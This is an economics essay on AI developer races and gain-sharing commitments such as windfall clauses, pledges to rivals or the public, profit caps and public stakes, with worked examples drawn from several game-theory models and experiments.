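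The paper's policy conclusions depend on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk, so a cap on computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Above it, extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, though consolidation weakens competition for customers. A cautious government project can also help by encouraging private developers to take more care.

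The researchers are more positive about commitments than the three-firm race would suggest. If one of two firms in the simplified example commits to spending only 10% on speed, its rival does best by cutting its own share from 20% to about 15%, and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm then expects 22 million instead of 20 million, while its rival expects 38 million, so each firm would rather the other committed first.

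In the three-firm race, by contrast, rivals speed up slightly when one firm slows down. The results differ because of the shared danger, which gives a firm a better future to protect when its rival becomes more careful, so it takes more care itself. Whether a promise like Anthropic's slows other developers therefore depends on how much they fear a disaster. If they think the danger is small, they will try to get ahead.

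### Releasing too early or too late

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. Either system may be unsafe, and if one is, the other probably is too. The first firm to release gets more of the market.

Competition can lead firms to release AI systems too early or too late. If being first is valuable, two competing firms may both release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. But if tests reveal little and the two systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and see what goes wrong. As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When it is higher still, neither releases early, which would also maximise their joint profit.

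A mandatory testing period helps most when tests find most of the dangers. When only real use reveals them, a long wait mainly delays learning. The delay is acceptable if a mistake would be catastrophic, and Choi and colleagues find that both firms should usually wait in that case. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which may not be possible once a model's weights are public.

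Making firms pay for harm solves part of the problem. The share of the harm a firm pays for should equal its share of the benefits. In the three-firm example, the winner earns 100 million of the 150 million the invention is worth, so it should pay for two thirds of any damage. Competing firms may still release too early under this rule, because each gains by taking customers from its rivals. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation based on risk.

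### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a close rival that shares the right values, and to help it instead, would end a race at its most dangerous point and add the loser's staff and computing power to the winner's. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets those conditions, so it can find a reason to refuse, particularly when it has the most to lose by helping. The promise could also move the race to an earlier stage, as Kitch's early patents can, because whoever takes the lead also gains OpenAI's help.

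The promise in OpenAI's charter probably no longer has any force. OpenAI kept the charter when it reorganised in October 2025 but has continued to compete with rivals that are at least its equals. Karpf described Anthropic in September 2026 as "beating OpenAI at its own game". The ceilings that Altman and Brockman proposed two months later would bind every developer without requiring any of them to concede.

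### What a workable agreement needs

Inspectors need a limit they can check, and no single measure is good enough, as the dispute over perplexity shows. A rule could combine a cap on computing power, a varied set of capability tests and a waiting period, so that a developer who evaded one would still be constrained by another. Someone other than the developers should set the limits and revise them as methods improve.

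To verify an agreement on pace, evaluators need to see training runs and unreleased models, and to report breaches within weeks. The penalty for a breach must be larger than what the developer could gain before evaluators catch it.

Firms may have little reason to sign an agreement on pace unless **all serious competitors** join. Suppose two of the three firms in the example agree to run at 0.10 and the third stays out. The outsider speeds up to 0.155 and expects about 23 million. The two members expect about 17 million each, the same as under free racing, so they gain nothing by signing. If the outsider had to spend four times as much to reach any given pace, each member would gain only about 0.6 million from the agreement.

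The most important developers outside an agreement among American companies are Chinese. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that hold back Chinese developers. On these figures, the controls make an agreement among American companies slightly more attractive. They also give China a reason to refuse a limit that would preserve the American lead. So far, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful for building trust but doesn't limit the pace of development.

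AI developers who privately agree to slow down risk violating competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support. If a legislature sets the limit, developers can obey it without making an agreement with each other.

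## Would sharing the gains slow AI developers?

Sharing the gains slows a race by an amount that depends on who receives the money. Suppose each firm in the three-firm example promises to give away the same share of its 100 million prize if it wins. The table shows the share that slows all three to the efficient pace of 0.10, with amounts in millions.

| Recipient | Share given away | Prize gap | Expected profit of each firm |
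|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (free racing) | 0% | 100 | 17 |
| The two rivals | 37.5% | 44 | 20 |
| A public the firms care nothing about | 50% | 50 | 8 |
| Causes the firms value at half | 60% | 40 | 5 |

If the winner gives a million to its two rivals, the gap between the winner's prize and each rival's shrinks by 1.5 million, because the winner loses a million and each rival gains half a million. Giving the million to the public shrinks the gap by only a million, so the winner would have to give away more to narrow it by the same amount.

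In the last row, a firm values two dollars given to the cause as much as one dollar of its own, whoever gives them. The firms must promise more in this case because they want the donation to come soon, which still gives them some reason to hurry. If they valued the cause as highly as their own profits, they would have to promise a 75% share. The 5 million in the table counts only money. When each firm includes what the donation is worth to it, it expects the equivalent of 28 million, more than it gets from racing.

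A windfall clause covers only extremely large profits, which may greatly weaken its effect. If those profits make up a tenth of the expected prize, giving all of them to the public lowers W to 90 million and the pace only to about 0.137.

### When only one developer promises

If only one of the three firms promises half its prize to the public, its pace falls to about 0.089 and its two rivals speed up to about 0.151. The combined pace falls a third as much as it would if all three made the promise, and society gains about 2 million instead of 6 million.

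The generous firm's expected profit drops from 17 million to about 5 million, while each rival's rises to about 20 million. The firm could do slightly better by promising the money to its rivals, at 25 million each. They would then stay at about 0.145, because they would gain from its success. The slowdown would be about two fifths of the full amount.

### When developers buy speed with safety

The firms in the example spend money to move faster. AI developers can also move faster by skipping tests and precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the standard model of this choice.

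Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Enmity is therefore this model's version of the prize gap.

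Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win by setting its own safety at s − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the follower will cut safety whenever es is greater than 0.2. The leader still wins, but it has to lower its safety to 0.2/e to deter the follower. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

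More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ of 1.5, the risk of disaster is 25% if nobody knows anyone's capability, 50% if each team knows only its own and 52% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows a rival is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, and with five teams and no information, the risk is 70%. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the risk from 52% to 30%.

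The race is safer when skill does more than recklessness to determine who wins (a high μ). Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little time.

### What a pledge does to safety

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. The winner gives away a share t of its prize. A number d measures how little the firms value the donation: at 0 it is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is worth nothing to them. If there is no disaster, the payoffs become:

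- Winner: 1 − td
- Loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d)

Dividing the loser's payoff by the winner's shows that the pledge has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity by

(1 − t) / (1 − td)

If firms pledge half the prize to causes they value at 60 cents on the dollar, then t = 0.5 and d = 0.4. The factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which lowers an enmity of 0.5 to about 0.31. The leader with an advantage of 0.2 now chooses a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. In a two-firm race with μ = 2, the average risk over all possible leads falls from 23% to 15%. Pledging the whole prize eliminates the risk as long as d is below 1, because firms no longer care who wins.

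If d is 1, however, the factor is (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1, and the pledge does nothing for safety. This is surprising, since giving half the prize to a public that firms cared nothing about was enough to reach the efficient pace in the three-firm example. In that example, firms gain speed by spending money on research. A dollar of research still costs a dollar after the prize has halved, so firms buy less of it. In the safety model, a firm gains speed by risking the prize itself. Halving the prize halves both what the firm gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster, so it takes the same risk as before.

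The two models therefore disagree about which causes should receive the money. Funding causes developers care about improves safety more, but funding other causes reduces spending more. In both models, paying rivals narrows the gap between winning and losing.

Real developers probably fall between the two. They spend money as well as cut corners, and in a disaster they would lose more than the prize, since their existing businesses could fail and their staff and owners could die. A pledge to share the gains doesn't reduce those other losses, so it should make developers somewhat more careful even if they place no value on what they give away.

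### Would developers join, and would they stay?

In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm therefore compares a race in which everyone is bound with one in which nobody is, and it can't stay out while the others restrain themselves. This assumption removes the problem of one firm binding itself alone, but it also means that a single refusal, perhaps by a foreign developer or a new entrant, cancels the arrangement.

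Under this rule firms often want to sign, because a safer race is worth more to them than the money they give away. In the two-firm race above, each expects a payoff of about 0.578 without a clause. With d = 0.4, a full pledge raises this to 0.60, but a half pledge lowers it to 0.575. Firms can therefore be more willing to sign a strong clause than a weak one, because the half pledge costs them money and still leaves much of the danger in place.

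Firms are also more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23% with two firms and 45% with five. In the five-firm race, each firm would accept a full pledge even to causes it valued at only 33 cents on the dollar, whereas in the two-firm race it would have to value them at 58 cents or more.

Bova and colleagues then ask what happens once firms learn who is ahead. The leader still gains from some clause if it values donations at 50 cents on the dollar or more, unless the race is already completely safe. With an advantage of 0.2 and d = 0.4, a pledge of about 71% makes the race fully safe and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71. They conclude that firms have no incentive to abandon an early clause mid-race, although they may want to renegotiate it.

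I think this conclusion is too strong. A leader that would sign some new clause might not keep the old one. Under a full pledge with d = 0.4, the leader gets 0.60 however far ahead it is. Without a clause, its payoff equals its own safety level, which is above 0.60 whenever its lead is more than 0.3. This happens in 72% of two-firm races. In 56% of these races, the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, so any pledge only lowers its payoff. An early pledge therefore has to be binding even if the firm later pulls ahead and regrets signing.

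The model also leaves out the period after the winner has succeeded and the danger has passed, when breaking the promise is most tempting. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They argue that firms gain so much from the clause that they have a strong reason to find credible ways of committing to it, but such ways may not exist.

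### Sharing with a rival who could deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals who each decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The leader pays a cost, I, and the system is safe with probability p. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader keeps the rest. If it isn't, both lose D.

Because both suffer the same loss, it drops out when a rival compares leading with following. A rival therefore deploys as soon as the system's value reaches

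I / [(1 − 2S)p]

Suppose deployment costs 10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival 100 billion. If the follower gets nothing, a rival deploys once the system is worth 12.5 billion, even though it should expect to lose money until the system is worth 37.5 billion, and the two rivals combined should expect to lose money until it is worth 62.5 billion. Each deploys early because, if it held back, the other would deploy and expose it to the same danger without the prize.

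Giving the follower 40% of the value raises the threshold to 62.5 billion. Equal sharing makes it infinite, since nobody gains by going first. A worse catastrophe requires a follower's share closer to half, such as 44% if each rival would lose 200 billion. The paper recommends erring on the side of too much sharing, because a delay only postpones some benefits, while a catastrophe may be permanent. With equal shares, though, each rival would prefer the other to pay the 10 billion, which recreates the waiting game.

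The paper calls this arrangement a windfall clause, but the money goes to the competitor. If the leader gave the money to a public that neither rival cared about, it would have to give away 80% to reach the same threshold. So the paper's results support sharing with rivals much more strongly than the usual proposal to share with the world.

The paper also considers making the leader post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of twice D, or 200 billion here, produces the right timing. The paper acknowledges that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, and suggests combining partial liability with a shared prize.

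### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

Sharing the prize weakens the contest between developers but does not reduce their disregard for the danger they create for each other. Gan separates these two motives in a model of three developers that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning relative to that rival by 2.5.

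When the developers race, they put half their computing power into research and take 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months. The next table gives the results for two assumptions about how dangerous full-speed development is.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
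|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the difference due to the contest, if it is removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if it is removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the effects of the two motives multiply. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, so every private reward for speed, including the prize, weighs three times as heavily against that danger. Removing either motive therefore achieves much of the reduction in risk that removing both would. In the high-risk case, the risk falls from 75% to 12% without the contest, and to 33% if each developer counts all the danger from its own research but still competes for the prize.

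In this model, shrinking the prize for inventing first lowers the risk of catastrophe considerably. In the high-risk case, the prize starts at three times what each developer is worth without it. Cutting it by two thirds lowers the share of computing power spent on research from 50% to about 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Giving that two thirds to a public the developers cared nothing about would have this effect. If the money went to the two rivals instead, a third of the prize would be enough.

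To slow the race, a pledge has to take a larger share from the winner than from everyone else. If each developer promised the same share of everything it was worth, whether it won or lost, nothing would change, because the pledge would shrink the prize and the value at risk in the same proportion, as in the safety model with a worthless donation.

Gan also finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop in risk is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring, close to the third that one firm's pledge achieved in the three-firm example.

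Publishing every capability finding immediately would work as well as the common rule. No developer could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger of its own speed. This is the most complete form of sharing with rivals, with developers sharing knowledge instead of money. It works only if they publish everything without delay, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who would read the same papers.

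The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that half the computing power goes to research and that the prize makes up half the industry's value, then chose the strength of the contest to match the assumed race. The contest is therefore large partly because a smaller one would not have produced such a fast race. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because impatience and disregard for others would push developers to go faster than that even without the contest.

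### When developers care more about winning than profit

All these models assume that developers weigh the prize against the cost of speed. Some developers may instead want above all to win, and so spend as much as they can without expecting to lose money. Sharing the gains would then have a quite different effect.

Suppose a developer that spends x million has a chance of 0.4x/(10 + x) of building the dominant AI, which is worth 100 million. It can spend up to 30 million and still expect to break even. Now suppose the government offers 25 million for a useful but less powerful system, and the developer's chance of building only that is 0.6x/(10 + x). This second prize raises its break-even spending to 45 million, and spending that much raises its chance of building the dominant AI from 30% to 33%. A 50% tax on the dominant AI, with no second prize, would lower its break-even spending to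 10 million.

Payments between rivals, such as a payment to runners-up, don't help here either. If every developer spends until it only breaks even, together they spend the whole expected reward, however they divide it. Only money that leaves the group, through a tax or a pledge to the public, reduces their spending. This reverses the ranking in the first table of this section, so the better recipient depends on whether the developers are trying to make money or trying to win.

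A government could also tax more dangerous systems at a higher rate, which would give developers a reason to build safer ones. But it would still be hard to judge the danger in advance, and firms might still move abroad.

### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing 338 participants, recruited online, as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

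Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 90%, a player who always chose unsafe against a rival who always chose safe would expect about 12 points. If both always chose safe, each would expect 59 points.

The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rival's last choice mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in that round.

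Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. The pattern also changed after a player's own unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be tested on new data.

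*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of any one model did.

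Falling behind had an inconsistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time in any position.

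It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most closely with an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same rules with a different story.

Neither experiment varied how players shared the prize. The winner took all 100 points unless there was a tie, so the results can't show whether a runner-up payment or a donation would make anyone more careful. They suggest that a developer's position and its rival's last move may matter more than models of gain sharing assume. A firm that falls behind may cut corners even when the financial reward for catching up is small. Running the same game with a 60–40 split, or with half the prize going to charity, would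 be an inexpensive way to test the effect of sharing.

### What money can't share

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize and that each part is as good as any other. This is true of profits but not of fame, because only one laboratory can be the first to build a machine that outthinks people.

Suppose each firm in the three-firm example would pay 50 million for the prestige of winning, and that its rivals lose as much prestige as it gains, so the social value is still 150 million. Free racing then runs at about 0.18 instead of 0.145. The winner would have to give its entire 100 million to the public to bring the rate back to 0.10. If the prestige were worth more than 50 million, no pledge to the public would be enough. Paying rivals could still work, but the winner would have to keep only 25 million and give each rival 37.5 million, and investors are unlikely to back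 a firm that earns less by winning than by losing.

Power is even harder to share, because the recipients depend on the winner to keep paying. A payment to the runner-up narrows the gap between winning and losing only if the runner-up can enforce it. If rivals expect the winner to become powerful enough to ignore courts and governments, they will treat the promised money as worth little and race to avoid being at the winner's mercy.

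The same problem affects rivalry between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is written with the United States and China in mind, and assumes that the winner would dominate the loser militarily as well as economically. A government that fears this won't slow down in return for a share of the profits. A clause between American companies also doesn't change the Chinese government's reasons for racing.

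Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce enmity that don't rely on money, such as building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Rivals can use these methods to share control as well as profit. A rival with a seat on the board of a joint project has less to fear from the project's success than one that only receives a share of the profit.

A developer may also race because it thinks it is the safest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have each defended their company's place in the race partly on the grounds that someone worse might otherwise win. In the paper's model, this belief raises the gain from going first by the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If a developer thinks its own system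 has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, and a catastrophe would cost it 100 billion, the belief is worth 10 billion. That covers the cost of deployment in the earlier example, so the developer would deploy at once, even if it had to give its rival half the value.

A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has a motive to finish first even if the profits are shared. The motive grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears, so the developers most worried about AI may be in the greatest hurry. If two rivals each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong. Sharing the profits would not reveal which, but independent tests of both companies' systems might.

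## Writing a gain-sharing commitment for AI developers

The most detailed plan for sharing AI profits is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), in which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits larger than any company has ever earned. They wanted the money to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and make the economic transition less turbulent, and they hoped the promise would encourage a norm of developing AI for the common good. They didn't aim to slow the race, and they tried to preserve the incentive to innovate. They discuss racing mainly as a danger to firms that sign, which might lose to firms that don't.

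Developers who wanted to slow the race could use the same kind of contract, but they would have to change most of its terms.

### What triggers payment

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as yearly profits, before income tax, of about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Tying the threshold to world output keeps it meaningful if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. A shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), instead defines a windfall as profits that a firm couldn't earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI. This definition is closer to what people worry about but harder to prove in court, because a large company earns money from many things.

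World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the threshold is about $1.2 trillion. No company has ever earned that much. Developers are already competing for much smaller profits, and a commitment affects their spending only if they think they may have to pay. A commitment meant to curb racing should start at the profit developers expect from winning.

The clause should also measure profits before deducting research spending. Otherwise, for a firm already making payments, it works like a profit tax with full deductions, which doesn't slow a race.

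O'Keefe and colleagues also consider using a company's stock-market value as the trigger. Managers can't easily lower it without upsetting shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### How much is due

The 2020 proposal includes an illustrative scale. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its band.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice owed |
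|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when a forecast puts world output at $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

Giving away 10% of the prize barely slows the three-firm race. Slowing it to the efficient pace requires giving away 50%, but under this scale even a firm that earned the entire world's output would owe only about 47%.

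The 1% band is there partly because small early payments give the recipient time to set itself up and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this band. In 2024, Apple and Alphabet each earned about $120 billion before tax, slightly above the threshold, and would have owed roughly $100 million each.

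A promise like this costs very little at first. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost of signing is $649 million, compared with the $447 million that the most generous American company gave away in 2015. The low cost makes the clause easier to sign, but it also means signing hardly changes what the firm spends on research at that point.

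The expected cost rises steeply as success gets closer. If the firm had a 20% chance of earning the same profits in ten years, the expected cost would be about $340 billion. A promise made earlier could restrain a firm at that stage, but a firm that hadn't yet signed would be unlikely to sign.

Taxes complicate the scale because American companies can deduct donations only up to 10% of their taxable income. In the top band, the clause takes 50 cents of each extra dollar and federal tax takes about 19 cents, leaving the firm 31 cents. If a government raised the tax rate to 60%, the two would take more than the whole dollar, and the firm would lose money by earning it. Calculating the donation from profits after tax would avoid this.

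### Who receives the money

O’Keefe and colleagues sketch three recipients:

- a fund whose expert managers finance the most effective projects they can find
- a trust that benefits everyone alive equally
- a group of teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals

All three are separate from the developer. But to gain developers' support, the proposal also suggests giving them some influence over the spending, which could make winning the race more attractive.

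A chief executive who owns 5% of a firm in the three-firm example gains 5 million if the firm wins. If the firm pledges half its prize, the executive's share drops to 2.5 million, but the executive may also get to direct a donation of 50 million. Winning is then worth more to the executive than it was without the pledge if they value each dollar given to a favourite cause at more than 5 cents. More generally, the pledge makes winning more attractive if executives value each dollar they direct at more than the fraction of the firm they own.

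Many heads of technology companies have strong, conflicting political views, and some might race harder to keep a rival from controlling a fund of that size. Developers can prevent this by naming the same recipient in every contract before anyone is clearly ahead, and by keeping their own managers off the recipient's board.

A commitment can also pay both rivals and the public. Suppose the winner keeps 60 million, pays each rival 15 million and gives 10 million to the public. The firms then run at the efficient pace, and each expects about 18 million, compared with 17 million from free racing. They could raise the public's share to about 12 million before free racing became more profitable.

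### Who must sign

Investors will prefer a developer that hasn't signed the commitment, because it can offer them a larger share of any windfall. To address this objection, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying in shares instead of cash. The recipient could hold bonds that turn into shares if the firm earns a windfall. The firm could still raise money by selling new preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

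Paying in shares instead of cash makes little difference by itself, since a company can sell shares for cash or use cash to buy them back. Exempting new investors from the pledge protects them but weakens the promise. Suppose a firm with 80 shares pledges half its profits and then sells 10 new, exempt shares. The pledge now covers 44% of its profits. After several more rounds of fundraising and a buyback of the original shares, it would cover almost none.

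A better commitment would give the recipient, at signing, a special class of shares that pay out only if profits become enormous. New investors would know what they were buying and would pay less for their shares. The existing owners would bear the cost, so a firm that signed alone would still be at a disadvantage.

That disadvantage disappears if every serious competitor signs. A contract can include a clause like the one in Bova and colleagues' model, which binds nobody until everyone has joined. An independent agent would hold the signatures, and the duties would begin when the last developer on the list signed.

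### Who can enforce it

Under the 2020 proposal, the developer makes the contract with the recipient, so the recipient can sue. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. They argue that its courts would judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, not by what the firm eventually had to pay. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him more than $5.3 billion. Shareholders would probably have three years from signing to challenge the promise. Even if a later challenge went ahead, a court would be reluctant to take away an innocent recipient's rights.

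This defence becomes weaker as the pledge becomes more useful against racing, because a pledge large enough to change a firm's research spending has a large expected cost. Directors could more easily defend a mutual pledge between rivals, because their own firm would receive money if it lost the race.

#### Escaping payment

A firm might try to move its profits to where the commitment doesn't cover them. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, found that multinational oil, gas and mining companies book a third of their profits in countries where they extract nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the worldwide profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so moving money within the group wouldn't lower the total. Selling the AI to an outside company at a fair price wouldn't help either, because the proceeds would count as profit,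 but a sale to a friendly buyer at a low price is harder to rule out.

A firm would have a strong incentive to find a loophole. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher argues that a firm earning $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. That figure assumes the clause takes nearly all of the firm's earnings. Under the illustrative scale, with world output at $268 trillion, the firm would owe about $1.7 trillion, which would still justify spending heavily on lawyers.

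A firm that rich might also bribe officials, threaten witnesses or ignore a judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the developer pay the recipient's legal fees, and giving the recipient shares in the developer. The recipient could also get access to any AI that would help the developer in court. They accept that none of this can guarantee the rule of law after such a shift in power.

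Rivals may enforce a promise better than a new charity would. They have money and lawyers, and they understand the technology well enough to notice a suspicious transfer. They would also be less likely to let the winner rewrite the contract, while a charity that depended on the winner for income might agree to worse terms.

#### Drafting for England and Wales

English law is relevant because Google DeepMind is based in London and companies elsewhere often choose it for international contracts. John Bridge, in *England & Wales & Windfalls*, is pessimistic about using it for a windfall clause. His main worry is that English courts usually award damages for a broken contract, and he doubts that these would come close to what the recipient had lost. The companion post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, recommends naming specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires,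 as the main remedy. It also favours payment in a special class of shares, because a court would be more likely to order the developer to hand over something the recipient couldn't buy elsewhere.

Issuing the shares normally requires a simple majority of shareholders, and overriding their right to buy the shares first requires 75%. This would be easy at DeepMind, because Alphabet owns all of it, but could be difficult at an independent company.

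Bridge is also somewhat concerned that English courts dislike broad duties of good faith and tend to interpret them narrowly. A developer could then keep to the exact words of its promise while defeating the purpose. He recommends several precautions:

- State the purpose at the start of the contract, so that a judge can see when the developer is acting against it.
- Include a general duty of good faith as well as duties for particular situations, such as selling or licensing an AI system.
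- Prohibit specific ways of escaping. For example, the developer could have to give notice before transferring intellectual property, so that the recipient has time to ask a court to stop it.
- Sign the promise as a deed, which is binding even if the developer gets nothing in return.

Competition law creates another risk. If most of the industry signed and publicly urged others to join, the British competition authority might treat this as an unlawful understanding between rivals. The promises would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A winner might welcome the ruling, since it could pay one fine instead of making years of payments. Bridge thinks this outcome is unlikely but advises companies to sign without much publicity and to ask the authority for an opinion first.

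Developers can sign a promise to give to charity quietly and separately, but in an agreement meant to slow a race, each developer needs to know that the others are bound. Such an agreement would also move money between competitors. For both reasons, approval from the authorities is much more important than it is for a charitable promise.

### What developers have promised so far

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. The cap reduced the prize for winning, but only for returns above that limit. In the three-firm example, the winner earns about ten times what it spent on research, so the cap would never have applied.

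OpenAI dropped its profit cap when it reorganised in October 2025. In May of that year, Sam Altman had said the cap made sense when a single AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is roughly what we would expect if the objection about investors were right.

OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares that have no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This stake gives the foundation a lot of money if OpenAI succeeds, but it doesn't give the company a reason to slow down. The right to extra shares works more like a windfall clause, because it takes value from other shareholders only after a very large gain. But at a 10% discount rate, a dollar lost in 15 years matters only as much as 22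 cents lost today, so the effect on current spending is small.

#### Why a public stake need not slow research

OpenAI has also proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to start a fund that would share AI profits with citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* reported that the company was in early talks with the US government.

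An ordinary stake of this kind shares in costs as well as gains, so, like a profit tax with full deductions, it doesn't change the pace. In the three-firm example, the pace would stay at 0.145 even if the public owned half of each firm.

The result changes if the company guarantees that selling new shares to pay for research will never reduce the public's percentage. Private investors would then provide all the new money, and the public would keep its full share of the prize. In the example, a 5% stake on these terms would slow the firms to about 0.141, and a 50% stake would slow them to the efficient 0.10.

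Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to take 50% of large AI firms' stock. If the public held ordinary shares without votes, the transfer of money would be enormous but needn't slow research at existing companies. But investors might fear a second seizure, which would shrink the prize they expected from new projects.

Voting rights could make more difference than a share of the gains. A public owner with half of every developer would gain nothing when one developer took the prize from another. If managers gave equal weight to their public and private owners, the contest motive would halve, and the three firms would slow to about 0.115. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone has no such effect and might make the government keener for OpenAI to win.

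#### The Anthropic founders' pledges

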